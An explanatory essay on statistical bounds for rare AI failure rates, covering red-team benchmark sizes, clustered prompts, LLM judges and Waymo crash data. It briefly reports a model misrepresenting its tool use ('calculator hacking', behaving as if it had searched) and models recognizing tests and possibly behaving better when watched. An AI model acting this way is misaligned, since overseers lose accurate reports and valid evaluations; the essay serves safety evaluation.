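# Distribution-free bounds on the rate of rare AI failures

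## What it takes to certify a failure rate

A distribution-free bound on a failure rate is an upper limit that an evaluator computes from test results and that holds whatever the distribution behind those results. Evaluators of AI systems want such bounds because they can run a system only so many times before release, and the failures they fear most (working instructions for a poison, a deleted company database) may be too rare to appear in those runs. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) define certification as verifying that the failure rate is below a chosen safety threshold. The failure rate is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in the failure the evaluator is counting. A rate means little unless the evaluator specifies what counts as one use, which could be a chatbot answer, a whole coding session or a mile of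 driving.

### Small rates and large numbers of uses

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all N uses pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 10⁻⁶, or one failure in a million uses, a service with a million uses a day should expect an average of one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is about 63%, since about 37% of days have none and about 26% have two or more. Over a week, the chance of at least one rises to 99.9%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers in a footnote but treats the daily probability as roughly N × p, where N is the number of uses, which gives 1 instead of 0.63. N × p is the expected number of failures, and it is close to the probability of at least one only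 when it is far below 1.

Real services are much larger. ChatGPT users sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. A year later, OpenAI reported more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ means about 2,500 failures a day. To have a 99% chance of no failures in a day, an operator would need a rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹².

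No test comes close to that volume. In one of the largest published efforts, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the opening parts of real ChatGPT conversations and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance is 9.5%. So nine times in ten, the evaluator would get a clean result (no observed failures) from a system that would fail a hundred times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations.

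### What 95% confidence covers

An upper confidence bound is a number computed from test data that is at or above the true failure rate in at least a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%. It can be computed whether or not the test found any failures. The bound varies from test to test because each test draws a different sample, while the true rate stays fixed. If a hundred teams each tested the same system on fresh samples and computed a 95% bound by the same rule, no more than about five of them should get a bound below the true rate. A certificate is a bound published together with the distribution it applies to and the assumptions it depends on.

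According to the guide *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, the 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes how often intervals from very many studies would contain the true value, if every assumption behind them were correct. A 95% upper bound of one in a thousand therefore doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below one in a thousand. For example, suppose a rule ignores the AI system and rolls a twenty-sided die, reporting an upper bound of 0 if the die lands on twenty and 1 otherwise. This rule satisfies the definition of a 95% upper bound for any system, but a reported 0 is no reason to believe that the system's failure rate is 0.

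*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for treating a confidence level as the probability that the true rate lies within the computed bounds. It traces the mistake to confusing what an analyst knows before seeing the data with what the analyst knows afterwards. Assigning a probability to the rate itself requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each possible rate was before the test, and evaluators with different priors will get different answers from the same data. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found the misreading widespread even among people with long experience and a good deal of education.

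A developer who issues forty certificates at 95% confidence should expect up to two of them, on average, to be false. The guarantee also depends on the whole testing rule, including when to stop. An evaluator who plans a test of fixed size, but then recomputes the bound after every run and stops as soon as it falls below the threshold, no longer has a 95% bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid under this kind of repeated checking, and applies it to the probability that the next output contains a type of failure that testers have not yet seen.

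A certificate can depend on many assumptions, as an audit of GPT-5.4 by Williams and colleagues shows. They calculated a detection threshold of 2.86 per 100,000 for new kinds of misbehavior from about 700,000 sampled ChatGPT turns. A kind that common would appear about 20 times in the sample on average. The audit found no new kind, which rules out any at or above the threshold with 95% confidence if the turns are independent draws, there are at most ten new kinds to find, and the audit never misses a kind that appears ten or more times. The last condition is the hardest to check. The direct evidence for it is one retrospective success, in which the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues describe this evidence as limited.

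### Four quantities behind "one in a million"

People who say that a model fails "one time in a million" may mean different things. The failure rate, defined above, is an average over uses. The elicitation probability, a term from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), is the probability that a fixed query produces the harmful behavior when the model's answer is sampled. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. The failure rate is the average of the elicitation probability over the distribution of queries.

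Two imaginary systems show how much the quantities can differ. In system A, every query has the same tiny chance of producing the failure. In system B, one query in a million always produces the failure and the rest never do.

| Quantity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Elicitation probability | 10⁻⁶ for every query | 1 for one query in a million, 0 for the rest |
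| Chance that a million fresh uses contain a failure | 63% | 63% |
| Average harm per use, if a failure costs $100 in A and $1 million in B | $0.0001 | $1 |

A random test cannot tell A from B. Someone who knows the bad query can, since it works every time.

Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. Neither figure is a failure rate over ordinary use. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt at manipulation, could change a query's probability of producing a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so the probability for one query is a poor estimate of the rate over a broader set.

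The probability that a future batch contains a failure depends on which queries arrive. For a known batch with elicitation probabilities q₁ to qₙ, Jones and colleagues compute it as 1 minus the product of the terms (1 − qᵢ). This averages out to 1 − (1 − p)^N if the queries are fresh independent draws, but that formula can be badly wrong if they are not. For example, if system B's one bad query spreads on social media, the old failure rate no longer describes the traffic.

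Average harm accounts for severity, which a count of failures leaves out. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, describes two configurations with the same failure rate, because the containment measure affects only whether a failure leads to harm. The harms that remain are the larger ones that escaped containment, so severity rises. Average harm could rise or fall, but an evaluator who tracked only the failure rate would see no change.

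### What "distribution-free" leaves in place

A "distribution-free" bound is valid whatever the shape of the distribution being sampled. When each test scores only 0 or 1, the failure rate determines the whole distribution, so the exact binomial bound needs no assumption about shape. Shape matters when the loss, a number that records how bad an outcome was, can take many values. An evaluator who assumed that dollar losses follow a bell curve could be far off. Distribution-free methods drop that assumption, though many of them need something else, such as a known maximum loss or a known variance.

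These bounds still depend on assumptions about how the test cases were obtained. The usual assumption is that the evaluator draws them independently from the distribution the claim is about. In practice, the draws may not be independent, or they may come from a different distribution. For example, a thousand prompts made by rewording twenty templates fifty times each are not independent draws. If rewordings of the same template tend to produce the same result, the test contains little more information than twenty prompts would.

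The bound also assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as real use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with file attachments and several other kinds of use, so they describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic. The model may also be able to tell a test from real use. When they asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real traffic, it labeled 98.9–100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a bound from that test does not apply to its behavior in real use, however many test cases were run.

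Exchangeability means that every ordering of the test and future cases is equally likely, which is a weaker condition than independence. Two cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because either order is equally likely, but they are not independent because an ace on the first draw makes an ace on the second less likely. An operator who shuffles a month of logs and tests on a tenth of them makes the tested and untested logs exchangeable, but the shuffle does not make next month's logs exchangeable with them. Conformal methods, which use past cases to set a limit for a future one, require exchangeability but not independence, as Feng and colleagues note.

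Li and colleagues note that if the failure rate may change arbitrarily from one draw to the next, past draws carry no information about future ones and the problem is hopeless. They can correct their bound for a distribution shift (a difference between the distribution tested and the one met in deployment) if the tester knows how much more common each kind of task is in deployment than in the test, and if that ratio has a ceiling. The tester then weights each observed failure by the ratio. This suits a tester who oversampled some tasks on purpose, but it helps less when nobody has measured the shift.

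A person or a model also has to decide whether each output was a failure. Evaluators increasingly use another language model as the judge, and they then count the outputs it flags rather than the true failures. Feng and colleagues write the flagged rate as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R, where R is the true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. If R is 1 in 10,000, TPR is 90% and FPR is 0.1%, the judge flags about 11 in 10,000 outputs, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, an imperfect judge tends to make very good systems look worse than they are and poor ones look better.

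Checking the flagged cases by hand removes the false alarms but not the misses, so the counted rate drops from above the true rate to 90% of it. A tight bound on the counted rate can then be below the true rate. To correct for misses, an evaluator has to look for failures among the outputs that the judge passed. Li and colleagues therefore require that every true failure have some chance of a ground-truth check.

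### Loose bounds and misleading bounds

Average loss is especially hard to bound when harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are frequent enough to make the average or variance of a sample an unreliable guide to the true one, which may even be infinite. For example, an insurer of riverside houses might receive claims only for broken fences and wet cellars for twenty years, and then face a flood that costs more than all those claims combined. The insurer's records before the flood would have been accurate but given almost no warning of it.

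Adversaries are a separate problem, because a failure rate estimated from random inputs doesn't describe someone who searches for the inputs that fail. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that users may search for inputs that cause catastrophic behavior with more resources than the testers had. It also suggests treating a red team (people hired to provoke failures) as a process that generates inputs, with its own probability of success. A bound on that probability is meaningful, but it applies only to that red team, not to a more persistent attacker.

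An upper bound on the failure rate is loose if it is true but far above the real rate. A bound of 1, for example, is always true but useless. Loose bounds keep acceptable systems off the market or force expensive extra testing. A method for computing bounds is misleading if its bounds fall below the real rate more often than its stated confidence allows, which lets unsafe systems through. A 95% method is allowed to miss one time in twenty, so a single miss does not make it misleading.

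A loose bound is easier to spot than a misleading one, because it is visibly large for the amount of data behind it. Checking whether a method is misleading requires knowing the true rate and repeating the test many times. Li and colleagues did this by treating 4,961 recorded coding sessions as the whole population, drawing samples from it in 1,000 trials, and comparing their bound with the true rate each time.

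More data usually tightens a bound, but if the test environment doesn't match production, the tighter bound can fall below the true rate. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 turns. The rate in production was 35.2, apparently mainly because the simulated environment did not match the real one. A test of 5,000 simulated turns with no failures would have given a 95% upper bound of about 60 per 100,000, correctly above the production rate. A million simulated turns at the forecast rate would have given an upper bound between 2 and 3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the production rate.

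## What a clean red-team benchmark proves

A red-team benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that ask an AI system for harmful things. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) audited eight evaluation suites to determine what a developer may claim when a model passes every prompt. Kaur concludes that current suites are large enough to test for failures that occur about once in a hundred prompts, but several orders of magnitude too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones.

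### The exact bound

A model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independently drawn prompts. The 95% upper confidence bound after a clean result is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 prompts, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result.

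Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for medical readers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero in more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has lost no patients in 100 operations can claim only that the death rate is below about 3%.

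If the test found k failures, the bound is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, and the formula for a clean result is the case k = 0. For larger k, software computes the bound as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses that form to set the level of uncertainty above which a model should decline to answer, and mentions Hoeffding's inequality as a substitute that takes less computation. With 520 prompts, one failure gives a bound of 0.91% and two failures give 1.2%.

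Some publications give a two-sided 95% interval instead, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The interval's upper end after a clean AdvBench run is 0.71%, so a reader needs to know which kind of bound the developer used.

The Clopper-Pearson bound is "exact" in the sense that its confidence never drops below the stated level when the draws are independent, though it can be well above that level. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the bound is always at least 0.57%, so it is never wrong for a model with a lower failure rate. But it may be very loose. If the true rate is one in a million, a clean run gives a bound about 5,700 times the true rate.

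*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns, from a Bayesian perspective, that a cautious 95% bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision as if it were the failure rate. The paper recommends stating a prior that uses everything known and working with the whole posterior distribution. Priors meant to express ignorance are no substitute, because they give different answers. After 520 clean prompts, a uniform prior gives an average failure rate of 0.19%, and the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that.

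### How often a bad model passes

Kaur also calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate would get a clean result, and calls it the false-certification probability. This is different from the chance that a model with a clean result has that failure rate. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, the false-certification probability is 73.1% on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, 59.4% on AdvBench's 520, and still 12.2% on the largest suite in the audit, which has 2,100 items. Getting it below 5% takes 2,995 prompts.

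Kaur did not run any models for these calculations, which use only the number of items in each suite and assumed failure rates. The main scenario assumes a rate of 1% for frontier models, and a scenario for common harms assumes 8%. Kaur calls these rates "defensible rather than authoritative" and expects other plausible choices to lead to the same broad conclusion, that the suites are adequate at a rate of 1% and inadequate at one in ten thousand. That seems right, since the conclusion follows from the sizes of the suites.

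The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contributes 250 safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too often. SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. A perfect score on either would not bound how often a model produces harmful text, so their rows in the audit are best read as showing what a red-team benchmark of the same size could establish.

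Comparing two models is harder than bounding the failure rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 22.6%. More prompts would not fix a comparison that uses unlike quantities or poor measurements. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates have one of these more basic problems.

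### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur compares two hypotheses to work out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Under one, the model fails at an elevated rate p, and under the other, at an acceptable rate r × p. Kaur usually sets r to 0.5 because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

The chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n at the elevated rate and (1 − rp)^n at the acceptable one. Their ratio is the likelihood ratio:

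Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the elevated rate by Λ. With p = 0.001 and 520 prompts, the model gets a clean result 59.4% of the time at the elevated rate and 77.1% of the time at the acceptable rate, so Λ is 0.77. Someone who gave the elevated rate a 50% probability before the test should now give it 44%.

When p is small, ln Λ is close to −np(1 − r). If the evaluator wants a clean result to cut the odds to a fraction τ of what they were, the number of prompts must be at least

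n ≈ −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

The formula also works in reverse. If nobody can afford more than N prompts, a clean result can meet the standard only when the elevated rate is above

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

With N = 100,000, τ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, p_min is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. For a failure rarer than that, 100,000 clean prompts would reduce the odds by less than half.

Kaur describes p_min as the limit of what a benchmark can certify, but p_min is based on halving the odds, a much weaker standard than a 95% upper bound. A clean run of 100,000 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, and lowering that bound to p_min, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, would take about 216,000 prompts. The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about cost. OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 sampled turns, though these were ordinary traffic rather than harmful requests. A benchmark of that size would have a p_min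 of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The fraction τ depends on the losses from wrong decisions and on the odds before the test. Let L be the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model has the elevated rate. Deployment has the lower expected loss once the odds fall to 1/L, so τ = 1/(L × O). A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. If the same regulator started at 100 to 1 in favor of the acceptable rate, τ would be 1 and no test would be necessary. Much of the disagreement about whether a benchmark is large enough could therefore come from different starting odds.

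Kaur's required sample sizes, with r = 0.5, are as follows.

| What a clean result would achieve | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at rate p under a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
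| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is large enough for the first three rows at a rate of 1%, and for none of them at one in a thousand.

At these sizes, acceptable models would almost never pass. With r = 0.5, an acceptable model's chance of a clean result is roughly τ. For example, when p is 1%, cutting the odds to a hundredth takes 915 prompts, and a model at the acceptable rate of 0.5% would get through all of them without a failure about 1% of the time. A clean result would be surprising at either rate and would naturally suggest that the true rate is far below both. An evaluator who wants acceptable models to pass should use a larger test, allow some failures, and compute the bound for k failures.

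A stricter judge may also move a category past the boundary. Kaur points out that p is the failure rate under a particular scoring rule, so a judge that flags borderline answers as well as dangerous ones raises p. The result then describes both kinds of answer.

A judge that misses failures causes the opposite problem. If it catches 90% of them and raises no false alarms, a clean AdvBench run supports a bound of 0.64% instead of 0.57%. Feng and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates from a small set of human-labeled outputs and tighten the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. The labeled set must include real failures, because the judge's detection rate can be measured only on those. One of their examples uses 100 human labels to test whether the failure rate is below 25%. But at a failure rate of 1%, 100 labeled outputs would contain about one failure, far too few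 to measure how often the judge misses them.

### When one failure outweighs a clean result

If exactly one of the n prompts produces a harmful answer, that failure is 1/r times as likely at the elevated rate as at the acceptable rate, while the n − 1 passes still favor the acceptable rate. The likelihood ratio is therefore (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1). For 520 prompts and p = 0.001, this result multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by 1.54, which makes it stronger evidence than a clean result, which would have divided the odds by 1.30.

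The gap grows as p falls. At p = 10⁻⁵, one failure nearly doubles the odds, and a clean result lowers them by about 0.3%.

A clean run and a run with a single failure have equal evidential weight when the rate p is about ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.133% for 520 prompts. At higher rates, the clean run has more weight. In Kaur's example, the rate is 1% and the clean run has 1.4 times the weight of the run with a single failure, measured on a logarithmic scale.

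That example is less striking than it sounds, because at 1% a clean result and a single failure both favor the acceptable rate. The expected number of failures in 520 prompts is 5.2 at the elevated rate and 2.6 at the acceptable rate, so a single failure is fewer than expected at either. Kaur notes that a single failure favors the elevated rate only when p is below twice the crossing point, or 2.67 in a thousand. A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that favors the elevated rate only when p is between 1.33 and 2.67 in a thousand.

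All of this concerns how often a model fails. One reproducible example nearly proves that a model can produce a certain output at all, but when the output is rare, a clean result provides almost no evidence about whether it can.

### When the red team adapts

Skilled red-teamers base each prompt on the previous answer instead of working through a fixed list. Kaur argues that the whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. Another trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

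Counting campaigns rather than prompts as trials makes a large difference to the exact bound. After one unsuccessful campaign, the upper bound at 95% confidence on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. After five it is 45%, and it takes 59 to get below 5%. An evaluator who counted the hundred prompts of a single campaign as a hundred trials would report a bound of 3%. Kaur considers this the most likely way to misapply the framework in the evaluator's favor.

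A few campaigns can still be strong evidence about which of two hypotheses is true. Suppose a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign is then nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one, so it divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as much at an elevated failure rate of one in a thousand.

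If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, an unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of only 1.5, and five such campaigns together cut them by less than one did in the earlier case. If the procedure succeeds equally often against acceptable and unacceptable models, its failure is no evidence either way. This could happen if the judge counts trivial or harmless answers as successes. Kaur's percentages are invented to show the structure of the argument, but they show why a high attack success rate is not enough to make a clean result meaningful.

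Kaur recommends measuring the success rate against unacceptable models on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Few developers report such a measurement, and a small number of campaigns leaves the rate very uncertain. A team that succeeded in ten campaigns out of ten against its control could claim, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate is at least 74%. At 74%, and with the 10% rate against acceptable models unchanged, an unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of 3.5 instead of nine. Kaur regards the success rate against acceptable models as even harder to measure, since it requires a model that is in fact acceptable. The control can also mislead if the model under test recognizes the evaluation.

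### Prompts that resemble each other

So far, n has been the number of independent draws. Prompts written from the same template or about the same request provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. This equals n if ρ is 0 and falls to the number of clusters if ρ is 1, because all the prompts in a cluster then give the same result.

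Kaur uses illustrative values, such as clusters of ten with ρ = 0.1, which give a design effect of 1.9. Measured values can be much worse:

- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones.
- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 questions from each underlying rule. The correlation averaged 0.896, which left an effective sample of around 130 and widened the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.
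- *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that allow for clustering were more than three times the usual ones. A threefold increase corresponds to a design effect of nine.

AdvBench is heavily clustered. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) grouped AdvBench's prompts by meaning and counted 58 distinct harmful behaviors, or about nine prompts for each. Comparing the wording alone would miss most of this clustering. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) removed near-identical text from a pool of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, and 491 of the AdvBench prompts remained.

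The effect on a clean AdvBench result depends on ρ. Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and suggests a beta-binomial model instead. In that model each cluster has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. Treating AdvBench as 58 clusters of nine prompts gives these bounds:

| Correlation within a behavior (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
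|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 289 | 0.79% |
| 0.5 | 104 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 58 | 5.0% |

Putting 104 into the exact formula would have given 2.8% instead of 1.8%, so the choice of correction matters. The beta-binomial bound is also not distribution-free, because it assumes that failure rates across clusters follow a beta distribution. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by counting each behavior as one trial. None of the 58 behaviors produced a failure, so with 95% confidence at most 5.0% of behaviors would. If the clusters are of equal size, the same bound applies to the failure rate over prompts, whatever the correlation within clusters. This bound still treats the 58 behaviors as independent draws from a wider population of harmful requests, although they were not sampled that way, and it covers only requests like AdvBench's, not real traffic.

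### Four prompts out of 328

Asking the same prompt several times also creates clusters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reports that Anthropic tested the model on 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards) found online. Anthropic judged the responses to four of the prompts more harmful than a standard refusal. If the prompts are independent draws, the two-sided 95% interval for the share of prompts that produce such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%, and the one-sided upper bound is 2.8%.

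But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers. The rate per answer is more relevant to a claim about deployment, because users receive answers. If Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, the four flagged prompts could account for 4 to 20 harmful answers, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The true number was probably in between, since according to the card the model went wrong in about half of the sampled answers to one flagged prompt.

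Even with that number, 1,640 answers would not count as 1,640 independent trials. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and sampled five answers per prompt from each, at the same randomness setting that Anthropic used. All five answers got the same label ("refuse", "partial" or "comply") except on 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. If the correlation between answers to the same Claude 2 prompt were 0.8, for example, the 1,640 answers would be worth about 390 independent ones, not many more than the 328 prompts.

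Such counts are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that included the exact numbers of failures and trials for a yes-or-no harm. None of the nine disclosures included the information about clustering that a reader would need to interpret such a result.

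## Driverless cars and fatal crashes

Waymo publishes the number of miles its taxis have driven without a human driver, along with a list of their crashes. An outsider can use these figures to bound the rate of fatal crashes, counting each mile as one trial.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fatal crashes occur no more than once per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo (2026) had reported more than 220 million through March, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week and probably passed 300 million in late August. Driving that distance without a fatal crash would have supported the bound, but people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars.

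### Two known crashes

The first fatal crash involving a driverless car happened in San Francisco in January 2025, when another vehicle hit a line of cars that included a stationary Waymo, according to NBC Bay Area. That September in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a turning Waymo from behind, landed in front of a second car and later died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

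A third death occurred in Dallas in August 2026. FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports that a car hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo going the other way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph by then and that police said nobody was at fault. The 271.3 million miles exclude this crash because they run only through June and come from five areas that do not include Dallas.

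When there are many trials and failures are very rare, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, which simplifies the exact bound. For two crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number of crashes is 6.30. Dividing that by the miles driven gives the upper bound on the crash rate.

| Fatal crashes counted | 95% upper bound at 271.3 million miles, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to bring the bound down to 1 per 100 million |
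|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 300 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 474 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 630 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 775 million |

The count of two comes from news coverage and federal crash reports, so it could be incomplete. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It does report 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about three such crashes, against 58 expected for human drivers. The number of fatal crashes is therefore very unlikely to be above three, unless Waymo left one out of this category because it didn't obtain the police report.

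The evidence is already strong that driverless cars have a lower rate of crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers. Three such crashes give an upper bound of 2.9 per 100 million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark of 21.

For deaths alone, the data don't yet show whether Waymo is safer than human drivers. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) quotes the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who pointed out that Waymo's two fatal crashes in 127 million miles were a worse record than the average American driver's one death per 80 million miles. Raifman agreed, however, that Waymo had not driven enough miles for a clear conclusion. The 95% interval around Waymo's figure ran from one fatal crash per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. By June 2026, Waymo still had only two fatal crashes, and its average had improved to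 one per 136 million miles, which is better than the human figure.

The comparison also mixes units. When two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate counts one death and the miles of both cars. When a Waymo and a human driver collide and someone dies, Waymo's rate counts the whole death but only Waymo's miles, which makes Waymo look worse. On the other hand, Waymo's cars have mostly driven on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less, where crashes are less likely to kill, and this makes Waymo look better.

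Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles. Human drivers would have about 25 deaths over that distance at the national rate. A driverless fleet with 16 or fewer deaths would have an upper bound below the human rate.

### Involvement and fault

Zipper reports that Waymo was not directly responsible for either of the crashes before June 2026. An evaluator who counted only fatal crashes that the car caused would count none, and the bound would drop from 2.32 to 1.10 per 100 million miles.

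Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault, because it considers fault a legal determination. This also keeps the count comparable with the human benchmark. A bound on at-fault crashes would have to be compared with a benchmark for at-fault crashes, which would be lower than one death per 80 million miles.

A count of every crash a driverless car is involved in includes many that no driver could have avoided. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. But a count of only the crashes the car "caused" can leave out others it contributed to. In October 2025 a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle touched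 the Waymo, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something makes contact with its car. A death in such a crash would therefore not appear in the comparison, whether it counted crashes by involvement or by cause.

### Requirements too strict to test

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, described the general problem in 1993 for software in systems such as airliners. A common "ultra-high reliability" requirement for these systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine.

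Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fit a trend to the failures found during debugging and extrapolate it, but they showed that this too needs an excessive amount of testing. The other is to run several separately written programs side by side, so that disaster happens only if they all fail at once. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But different programmers may make the same mistakes, and testing for joint failures that rare takes as long as testing the whole system.

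The same calculation applies to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are 100 times safer, a developer would need them to drive about 27 billion miles without a death, which would take about 130 years at 4 million miles a week.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini and others have since looked for a sound way to combine test miles with other evidence. Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches public roads, from simulations and design checks. A Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior distribution over failure rates, which nobody has grounds to specify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less detail in the prior.

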